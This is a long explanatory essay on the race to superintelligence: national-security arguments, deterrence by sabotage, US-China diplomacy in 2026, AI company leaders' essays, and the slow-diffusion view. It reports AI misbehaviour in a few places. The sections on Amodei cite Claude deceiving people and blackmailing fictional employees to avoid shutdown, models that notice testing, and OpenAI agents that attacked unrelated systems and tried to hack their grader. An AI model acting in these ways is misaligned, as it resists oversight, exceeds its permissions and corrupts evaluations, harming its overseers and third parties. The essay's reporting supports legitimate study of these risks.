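Aschenbrenner thought America was likely to lose its lead through poor security. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he points out that Google DeepMind rated its own security at level 0, on a scale where resisting the most capable states would take level 4. He was even more worried about algorithmic secrets, some of which a researcher could explain in an hour. Stealing them could help China as much as having a computing cluster ten times larger. In the worst case he describes, China steals an automated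 AI researcher just as the intelligence explosion begins, which lets it start one of its own.

He therefore predicts, in *The Project*, that the American government will take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. It need not nationalise the labs, which might instead merge more or less voluntarily and work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, with a core team of a few hundred researchers at a secure site. He doubts that a start-up could keep out Chinese spies, and he doesn't want a chief executive to command what would amount to the most powerful weapon in the world. He presents this mainly as a forecast, though he also calls it the only sane option. In early December 2026, private companies still ran the leading American projects.

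Much of the urgency depends on how soon AGI arrives. An August 2024 Lawfare article objected that if AGI is ten years away, desperate measures to win a race by 2027 are unnecessary, and the extra time could go into safety research and building trust between governments.

### How the idea reached American policy

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal the first of its 32 recommendations. MeriTalk quotes its call for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which the commission defined as AI at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. Axios (2025) interviewed two commissioners the following February and noted a broad appetite in both parties for outcompeting China. But support for competing with China is much wider than support for a state project to build AGI. *America's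 Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, examined what such a project would need. It recommended controls like those in the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group could use the technology unchecked, and warned that security takes years to build and can't be added at the end.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued instead for restricting chips in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1. Many commentators thought DeepSeek's low costs showed that American limits on chip sales to China had failed. Amodei replied that the savings were roughly in line with the usual fall in costs, and that companies spend such savings on training better models, so they want as many chips as ever. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to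 arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, he argued, both countries would have such AI. Otherwise, America and its allies might have it alone for a while, and since AI can help build better AI, they might turn a temporary lead into a durable one.

Aschenbrenner also supported the controls but expected less of them. He estimated that Chinese AI chips were only two to three times worse than Nvidia's in performance per dollar. China had also added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States had in total, and the largest data centres might run short of power before chips. He argued that chip controls would achieve little if China could steal the algorithms.

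The Trump administration adopted the language of a race but not the whole argument. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 described a race for global dominance in AI and proposed lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and power supply, and stricter enforcement of chip controls. It also planned to sell American AI systems to allies, because it reasoned that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards. A country can lead that kind of contest, for customers and influence, for years without decisively winning it. Contrary to Amodei's argument, the administration also loosened some chip controls. It allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China that summer and announced in December that it would allow sales of the more powerful H200.

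### Whether a short lead could become lasting dominance

At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In early December 2026, the best Chinese models were still some months behind. These comparisons cover only released models, so the gap between the best internal systems could be larger or smaller.

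A lead of a few months could matter a great deal if AI research speeds up. Suppose the leader automates its research and progress becomes ten times as fast, and its rival does the same seven months later. By then the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in 70 months, or nearly six years, at the old pace. If research only doubles in speed, the figure is 14 months. What happens next depends on r, which measures whether software progress can keep accelerating itself. If r is above 1, the gap in capability keeps growing even though the rival is never more than seven months behind. If r is below 1, the leader slows down first and the rival gains on it.

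Better software then has to become better weapons. The coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War had spent years building their equipment and training with it. AI might design a new interceptor in a day, but an army would still need factories to make thousands of them and tests to learn whether they worked. Cyberattacks need much less hardware, and Aschenbrenner relies heavily on superhuman hacking to argue that a lead of a few months might be enough.

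Nuclear weapons make dominance much harder to achieve. Katzke and Futerman (2024) observe in *The Manhattan Trap* that America might ultimately win an all-out war with China but won't risk losing a major city to do so. A leading state that could destroy 95% of a rival's warheads would still be deterred by the rest. It would need to be almost certain of destroying them all, using systems it had never used in a war.

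The lead also has to last despite spying and independent discovery. DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. RAND researchers consider algorithmic insights far harder to contain than model weights, because the insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, before the Soviet Union, helped by its spies in the Manhattan Project, built its own.

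America could have tried to prevent that by force but chose not to. A short lead in AI will probably last only if the leader uses threats, sabotage or war to stop others from catching up, and rivals can foresee this.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would sabotage the project rather than risk being dominated or having the rival lose control of its AI. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

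Sabotage could begin with covert interference in a training run and escalate to open cyberattacks and then to bombing data centres. If each side knows that the other can do this, neither gains by racing ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a dynamic that may soon exist, not recommending attacks, and they suggest ways to make it stable. They still want America to compete in AI, protect its chip supply and keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, but they reject trying to win a permanent monopoly.

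The threat works only if states can see how far a rival has got and agree on what would justify an attack. A software-driven intelligence explosion would make both difficult. It could take only a few months and run on chips already installed, so satellites would have nothing new to photograph. Nuclear deterrence had a clearer trigger because everyone could recognise a nuclear attack.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies another weakness. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only threat left would be missile strikes, a dangerously unstable situation. Aschenbrenner demands better security from the labs, but measures that keep out Chinese spies could also keep out the saboteurs on whom limited deterrence depends. China would then have to choose between accepting American superintelligence and starting a war.

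### Why racing might defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept the assumptions behind the case for racing to build superintelligence, but argue that they count against racing. The case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive. If so, China has a strong reason to attack or sabotage an American project before it succeeds. America could avoid this only if China hadn't recognised the advantage superintelligence would bring, couldn't tell how far along the American project was, or believed it could win the race itself. In the last case, the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

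A country that beat its rivals to superintelligence would still have to control it. Superintelligence would probably have to improve very fast to overwhelm every other military, and developers are most likely to lose control of it when it is improving fast. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. An American victory might therefore end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

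Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. They illustrate the trust dilemma with these payoffs, shown here for one of two identical states:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

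If p is the probability that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why they think a treaty could work even with inspections that are far from perfect.

The result depends on the value of racing alone, set here at 2. If it is 9, holding back is better only when a state is more than 50% confident that its rival will do the same. If it is 12, racing is better at any level of confidence, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman show with an example how mistrust can make racing rational. Suppose America thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which would be as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with its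 own survival would go ahead.

Aschenbrenner had already argued, in favor of racing, that a treaty would be unstable because either side could break out of it and win within months. The arms treaties of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so cheating would have gained little. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would be more like a world with no nuclear weapons, where the first country to build a few would have a huge advantage. He also argues that a comfortable lead makes the project safer. A two-year lead would let America spend six months on safety at a critical moment, which a two-month lead would not. Once its victory was certain, America could offer China a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs if China accepted rules against the spread of the technology.

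This reply addresses the danger of losing control better than the danger of war. The moment when an American victory becomes certain is also China's last chance to prevent it. Aschenbrenner concedes that the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous", and hopes that the offer of a deal would come in time. He trusts courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders to restrain the winning government, but Katzke and Futerman fear that superintelligence would overpower these institutions.

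Verification is a weak point in their own proposal. They expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. But AI companies use their largest data centres to train the models they sell, and those models may also help to automate AI research, so inspectors would have to know what was happening inside the building. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with far fewer chips.

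Other critics think talk of a race is itself dangerous. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that his essays put national security ahead of humanity's and are too pessimistic about international cooperation. In the trust dilemma, such talk does direct harm, because each government that hears the other describe a race as inevitable will lower its estimate of p. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

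### What Washington and Beijing said in late 2026

China's president, Xi Jinping, visited the White House on September 24, 2026, and called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while President Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Two days later, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported a White House announcement that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. A Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026) described talks on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents.

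CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The phrase in the dialogue's name therefore covers AI in general, and its use doesn't mean that either government expects what Aschenbrenner predicted.

In November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In a television interview on November 20, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Eight days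 later, Udinmwen wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. A rule about military decisions would limit how armed forces use AI, but both countries could follow it and still race to build superintelligence. Neither measure would let either government check what the other is training.

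## What the heads of AI companies have written

The heads of the companies that train the most capable AI models have their own version of the thesis. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agree that AI more capable than people is close, that it could make the world far richer and healthier, and that the transition will be dangerous. In 2024 both wrote mainly about the benefits. By late 2026 Amodei was calling for limits on the pace of AI progress, and Altman had backed the call.

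### Altman's case for abundance

In September 2024 Altman wrote in his essay *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which would mean roughly the early 2030s. His reason was that AI models had kept improving as developers trained them with more compute, and he expected this to continue. He wanted the world to build enough chips and power plants, because he feared that scarce AI would become a tool for the rich and a cause of wars.

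In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started." He believed that the least likely part of the work, the scientific insights behind models such as GPT-4, was done. He expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, though people would still love their families and swim in lakes. He wrote little about danger, but warned that a small misalignment, a gap between what a model does and what people want from it, could do great harm when hundreds of millions of people use the model.

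On June 8, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a plan for the company, *Built for broad benefit*. It compares AI to electricity, whose arrival in a rural American town in the 1920s changed ordinary life gradually and unevenly. TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* lists their goals as an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy and a personal AGI for everyone.

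The plan, in which OpenAI aims to automate AI research, also covers what to do if progress becomes too fast. Altman and Pachocki want an international body that could coordinate a slowdown at the frontier while safety work catches up, according to the Chinese financial journalist 赵 in *OpenAI官宣IPO后，Altman发文阐述“三大目标”*.

### Amodei's "powerful AI" and what limits it

Amodei gave a much more detailed account of the benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024. He dislikes the term AGI and writes instead about "powerful AI", which he defines by what it can do:

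- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so it can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
- It can do whatever a person working remotely can do, including ordering materials and directing experiments.
- It can work alone for hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
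- Its owner can run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person, on separate tasks or together.

Amodei called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, but he set the timing aside to ask what would happen in the five to ten years after it arrived.

Amodei argues that five things would limit what AI could do even if intelligence were plentiful, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. First, cells and animals grow at their own speed, so experiments take a minimum time, and many have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Second, data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are many clever theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Third, some systems are chaotic, and even enormous computing power would let AI predict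 them only slightly further ahead. Fourth, laws, habits and governments hold back technologies that work, as happened with nuclear power. Fifth, AI can't break the laws of physics.

He expects these limits to slow AI most at the start. Over time, AI could find ways around many of them, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals. He therefore rejects both the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little.

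Amodei mentioned the loop in which AI improves AI only in a footnote. He thought it would probably happen but would matter less than readers might imagine, because experiments and institutions would still determine the pace of science outside AI. Within two years, he made that loop his main reason for slowing down.

### A century of biology in five to ten years

Amodei's best-known prediction is that powerful AI would let biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". Amodei, who trained as a biologist, bases this on how discoveries in biology were made. MacAskill and Moorhouse later reached a similar figure for technology as a whole by projecting the growth of research effort.

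He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He believes such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. A small number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that they depend more on skill than on luck or long experiments. Many come from small projects that few people thought promising. Some could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool. Because most discoveries don't depend on each other, AI could pursue many at once.

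Amodei's CRISPR example is less clear than he suggests. For much of those 25 years, biologists didn't know what the system was for. They worked it out in the 2000s, once enough genomes of viruses that infect bacteria were available to compare it with. Part of the delay therefore came from a shortage of data, which is one of his own five limits. His list of discoveries also includes only successes, so it doesn't show how many equally clever people worked on problems that nobody could have solved at the time.

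He doubts that AI could produce 100 years of progress in a single year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. The average speed could be the same, at 100 years of progress per year, but the longer period leaves more time for experiments. Researchers have to build equipment, wait for animals to grow and try again when something fails. A million more geniuses could do more of this work in parallel, but they couldn't remove the delay.

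Clinical trials seem to be the obvious obstacle to Amodei's prediction, since a new drug can spend many years in them. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. A typical cancer drug adds a few months of life, and researchers need a huge trial to detect such a small benefit and weigh it against the side effects. Drugs that work very well get through much faster. By his count, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. He thinks his prediction could hold if trials took about a year per drug, as long as many drugs went through them at once. Faster trials would help least with ageing, where it may take decades to see whether a treatment works, so he admits that scientists could double the human lifespan within the ten years he predicts without yet knowing they had.

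He expects results including the prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, the prevention of Alzheimer's, and a fall of 95% or more in both cancer deaths and new cases. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year and concludes that human scientists are already on course to eliminate most cancer this century. At that rate, deaths would fall by about 87% in 100 years, and the 95% fall he forecasts would take nearly 150. He also expects lifespans to double to about 150 years, because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. That comparison is weaker because, as he acknowledges, much of the earlier gain came from saving children from disease, which is a different problem from slowing ageing.

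He is less confident about outcomes that depend more on people and institutions. He calls economic growth of 20% a year in poor countries his "dream scenario" and does not forecast it. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy or peace. He wants a coalition of democracies to get powerful AI first and share the benefits with countries that join them.

### The five risks he set out in January 2026

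Amodei wrote about the dangers at similar length in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027, and that they can take ten actions for every one of ours. A national security adviser would have five worries:

- The new country might have hostile goals of its own. In Anthropic's experiments, its model Claude had deceived people, and had sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who were about to shut it down.
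- Terrorists might use it. At present, anyone able to make a biological weapon is probably a highly trained scientist with a lot to lose. AI could give the same ability to a "disturbed loner".
- A government or company might use it to seize power, with mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and armies of drones that never refuse an order.
- It might put huge numbers of people out of work and make a few people extraordinarily rich. Amodei had predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.
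- Rapid progress might do harm that nobody intended. Attempts to make people more intelligent could also make them unstable, for instance, and people might come to let AI direct their lives.

Amodei doesn't think that AI will inevitably turn on people. The usual argument that it will is that power helps with almost any goal, so a system trained to achieve many goals will learn to seek power. He replies that AI models don't pursue one goal single-mindedly. They pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from, and further training strengthens some of these. But this mix of motives also makes their behaviour hard to predict, and some models can tell when they are being tested, so good results may not show how they behave elsewhere.

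His remedies were moderate. He wanted companies to train models to have good values, study what happens inside them and publish the problems they find. He also called for laws requiring this openness, higher taxes on great wealth, and controls on chip sales to China. He thought stricter rules should wait until there was stronger evidence for them. He wrote that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable", because other companies would carry on, and authoritarian countries would carry on even if every democracy stopped. He could imagine at most a slight slowdown, in which democracies used part of the lead that the chip controls might give them.

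### Why Amodei changed his mind about slowing down

By January, Amodei had moved the feedback loop from a footnote to the main text. He wrote that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work, and that a generation of AI might build the next one by itself within one or two years. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's wise, tree-like creature who takes a day to say hello.

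On September 12, 2026, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control it.

His other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to do. Some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and they tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet by hijacking its computers, at a cost of hundreds of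 billions of dollars. He added that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

The incident is good evidence that agents can behave this way outside a staged experiment. The forecast of a much larger attack is less certain, because it assumes that capabilities will keep growing quickly while neither the agents' behaviour nor the internet's defences improve much.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, to check whether it was keeping its promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would help, since some of these agreements would raise legal problems. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as each side could verify it. Anthropic immediately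 committed to the first step. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*, noted that no lab had made a unilateral commitment of this kind before, but called the measures modest. Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported the essay.

In 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Amodei still thinks a pause then made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so he believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. His argument depends on the lessons carrying over to much more capable systems. If those systems differ from today's models as much as today's differ from those of 2023, the extra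 time will reduce the risk less than he hopes.

Amodei developed the plan in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he proposed laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and require companies to have evaluators inside them. The laws would also pace frontier development in general and set a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds its successors without people. Anthropic had by then begun working with such evaluators. Amodei still opposes a halt, which he considers unworkable and undesirable, but he has given up his January view that only a slight slowdown was possible. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

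### Clark's evidence that the singularity has begun

On October 17, 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists and central bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that "the singularity is here". He published the lecture in his newsletter as *Import AI 477*. He uses "singularity" to mean a period in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. He takes the idea from the writer Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would greatly speed up progress and produce still greater intelligence.

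Clark thinks AI can reverse the decline of the past 50 years in how much each researcher produces, and his evidence comes from four fields:

- In software, AI is more capable and efficient than the vast majority of engineers, and Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years.
- In mathematics, researchers have used AI to propose solutions to famous problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem, the Jacobian conjecture and several questions posed by Paul Erdős. In many cases the central insight came from the AI.
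- In biology, researchers have used AI to design viruses from scratch and to find possible drugs, and patients in trials are already taking drugs that AI largely designed.
- In robotics, AI can increasingly operate laboratory equipment by itself, which could speed up experiments on batteries and other materials.

Clark thinks the most important point is that a single frontier model can do most of this. A better model should therefore help in every field at once, unlike a better microscope, which helps only the people who use it.

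The mathematical results are the strongest part of this case, because other people can check a proof and mathematicians had failed for decades to solve these problems. The examples from biology are at an earlier stage, since a drug in a trial may still fail. Similarly, writing more code doesn't necessarily mean making more progress. Clark's examples show AI doing important work in several fields, but his definition concerns the speed of science as a whole, and he offers no measurement showing that it has increased. The examples are good evidence that the change he describes could be starting, but weaker evidence that it has arrived. Altman had announced the takeoff 16 months earlier, when there was much less evidence for it.

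### Where they still disagree

All three now expect AI research to be largely automated within a few years, and all three would accept some kind of slowdown. They differ most clearly on who should have the technology. Altman wants to give everyone a personal AGI because he thinks widely shared power makes a society more resilient. Amodei fears that giving everyone a genius-level AI would mean giving it to some people who want to kill millions. He would spread the benefits widely but put much stronger safeguards on the AI's abilities.

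They also differ on how a slowdown might come about. In October 2026, Altman told OpenAI staff about three possible endings, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The Chinese outlet 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) gives the details. Altman prefers an international agency that would check the most capable models, like the one that inspects nuclear sites. In the second ending, the leading labs would merge. He called this the "Demis" plan after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had suggested in 2025 that countries develop AGI together, much as they do particle physics at CERN. Altman rejected the third, in which one company gets so far ahead that it can stop all the others.

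He also told staff that OpenAI couldn't afford to fall behind while everyone waited for an agreement. Amodei was willing to let evaluators in before his rivals did, but he too made limits on the pace of progress depend on other companies and governments. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working to set up a standards body by early 2027, though they hadn't agreed whether it should test models itself or leave that to others. Clark had said in a lecture at Oxford in May, published as *Import AI 458*, that slowing down would probably be good if the world could do it together, but that without such an agreement, companies and countries would keep competing at "breakneck speed".

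### The predictions that have come due

Altman predicted in 2025 that AI systems able to "figure out novel insights" would probably arrive in 2026, and they did. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős about distances between points, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Mathematician Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* explains the result. In late 2025 Altman had also made a forecast that proved too cautious. He predicted "small new discoveries" by 2026 and possibly big ones by 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

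Other predictions are harder to score. OpenAI aimed to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026. That month, it published a report on how coding agents were changing its researchers' daily work, which the programmer Willison (2026) discussed. An intern's job is vague enough that people could disagree about whether such agents do it. Clark predicted in May that by November AI would be "highly relevant" both to progress in biology and to the risk of biological weapons. The use of AI to design viruses supports this prediction, though its wording would make it hard to prove wrong.

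Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI, 2026, has also arrived. Models can now prove previously unproven theorems and write difficult software, but no released model meets his whole definition, which includes ability in most fields and working independently for weeks. This doesn't refute him, since he said only that such AI could come that early. He also aimed to train Claude in 2026 so that it almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution, the document of values Anthropic uses in training. The incidents he acknowledged in September count against his meeting that goal, although "almost never" allows a few.

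The predictions that matter most for the thesis fall due later:

| Due | Prediction or goal | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Robots that can do tasks in the real world may arrive | Altman |
| March to September 2027 | A group of AI agents could be able to take over the internet | Amodei |
| April 2027 | People working with AI make a discovery that later wins a Nobel Prize | Clark |
| January 2027 to January 2028 | One generation of AI may be able to build the next by itself | Amodei |
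| March 2028 | AI does a large share of OpenAI's research alongside people | Altman and Pachocki |
| December 2028 | AI can design its own successor without help | Clark |

OpenAI's goal for March 2028 has become less ambitious. In 2025 the company aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by that month. In the June 2026 plan, the automated researcher is still a goal, but Altman and Pachocki expect AI and people to be doing much of the research together by March 2028.

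## The view that AI will spread slowly, as earlier technologies did

Some researchers and economists expect that even if AI is doing much of OpenAI's research by March 2028, as the company hopes, most people's work will look much the same a year later. They think AI could matter as much as electricity did, but that the change will take decades. In their view, a technology changes the world only as people turn it into useful products, learn to use them and reorganise their work around them. This spread through firms, institutions and daily life is usually called diffusion.

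The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* came out. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and Narayanan has since compared AI's importance to that of the industrial revolution. A change that large would meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to have decades to adapt and to stay in control throughout. They argue that human power comes mostly from tools and knowledge, and that AI is another tool. In most kinds of work, they expect people using AI to do about as well as any AI acting alone. They predict, for example, that AI won't be much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections.

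### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to a changed economy into stages. Narayanan used software as his example in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a lecture he gave at a machine learning conference in July 2026.

| Stage | Example from software | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models that can write code | Computing power and the supply of new ideas |
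| Application | Coding agents | Testing in real conditions, and know-how that nobody has written down |
| Adoption | Programmers learn to direct and check agents | The time people need to change their habits |
| Institutional change | Companies might make their own software instead of buying it | Reorganising firms, retraining workers and changing laws |

Their main precedent for the last stage is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. The first owners to electrify replaced the engine, kept the rest and gained little. The large gains came when owners realised that they could send power wherever they needed it, and rearranged the whole factory around the production line. This also required new ways of hiring, training and managing workers. The benefits appeared in productivity statistics about 40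 years after Edison's first generating station opened.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that having access to a tool is different from using it, so an AI company's ability to offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day does not show that adoption is fast. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours. In September 2025, the two wrote in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users tried a reasoning model on a given day, almost a year after ChatGPT first offered such models. Both figures are good evidence that user counts can mislead, but they predate the widespread use of coding agents, so they are weak evidence of the speed of adoption in late 2026.

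Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will suddenly take over most of the economy, because once machines can do a task, its price falls and people move to work that machines can't yet do, including new kinds of work. They expect much of that new work to be specifying what AI should do and checking that it has done it.

### Why high-stakes uses move slowest

Diffusion is slowest where a mistake could kill someone or ruin a life. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people, such as predicting which defendants will reoffend. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Simple methods are easier to check, and a complicated model can fail in ways that its testers miss.

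They give the example of a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, the treatment for sepsis, so in the tests it had used information it wouldn't have when a doctor needed a warning.

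The need for safety also slows learning. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. This took more than two decades because the cars had to be safe enough for public roads at every step.

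This argument is persuasive for medicine and transport, where regulators and courts can punish recklessness. It applies less well to people who don't care about safety or the law. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, so they leave Aschenbrenner's central fear, a sudden military advantage, largely unanswered.

### What they have kept and changed in 2026

Narayanan still expects institutional change to take decades, and in July he said it had hardly begun even in software, where people adopted agents early. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering the result, which includes testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for it. They think AI mainly speeds up writing the code, which Narayanan put at perhaps a third of the work.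 An engineer who spends a third of the week coding would get only one and a half times as much done if coding took no time.

They also think unreliability holds agents back. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks might always succeed at some kinds of task and never at others, and a company could then safely give it the first kind. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on every kind of task, which would make it very hard to use unsupervised. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply, but reliability improved by only five to ten percentage points.

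Their position on AI that improves itself has shifted more. In 2025 they thought automation was more likely to increase gradually than AI was to take over its own development in a single moment. In a footnote that September, they conceded that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happened. Narayanan put this condition up front in his July lecture and said the framework holds "unless and until" there is such a break. He takes the companies' plans to automate AI research seriously, but doesn't think success would automatically produce superintelligence. For instance, a laboratory can't shorten a clinical trial by improving its software.

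Narayanan expects self-improvement to help most where success is easy to measure, such as making models run faster, and least with creativity. He thinks AI is nowhere near making the surprising connections behind great discoveries. AI's recent mathematical discoveries are strong evidence against this, though people can check the answers in mathematics.

His team has studied work that is harder to check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the team gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on them. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' authors, who knew the problems well, graded the work, but they may have been hard to impress with an approach different from their own. Two papers is also a very small sample.

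### Acemoglu's estimate of the economic effect

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, tried to put a number on AI's effect in a 2024 working paper, which appeared in a journal as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He estimated the increase in total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital, over ten years. His method relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in economics. It implies that when some tasks become cheaper, productivity rises by roughly their share of output multiplied by the average cost saving:

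4.6% of output × 14.4% average saving ≈ 0.66%

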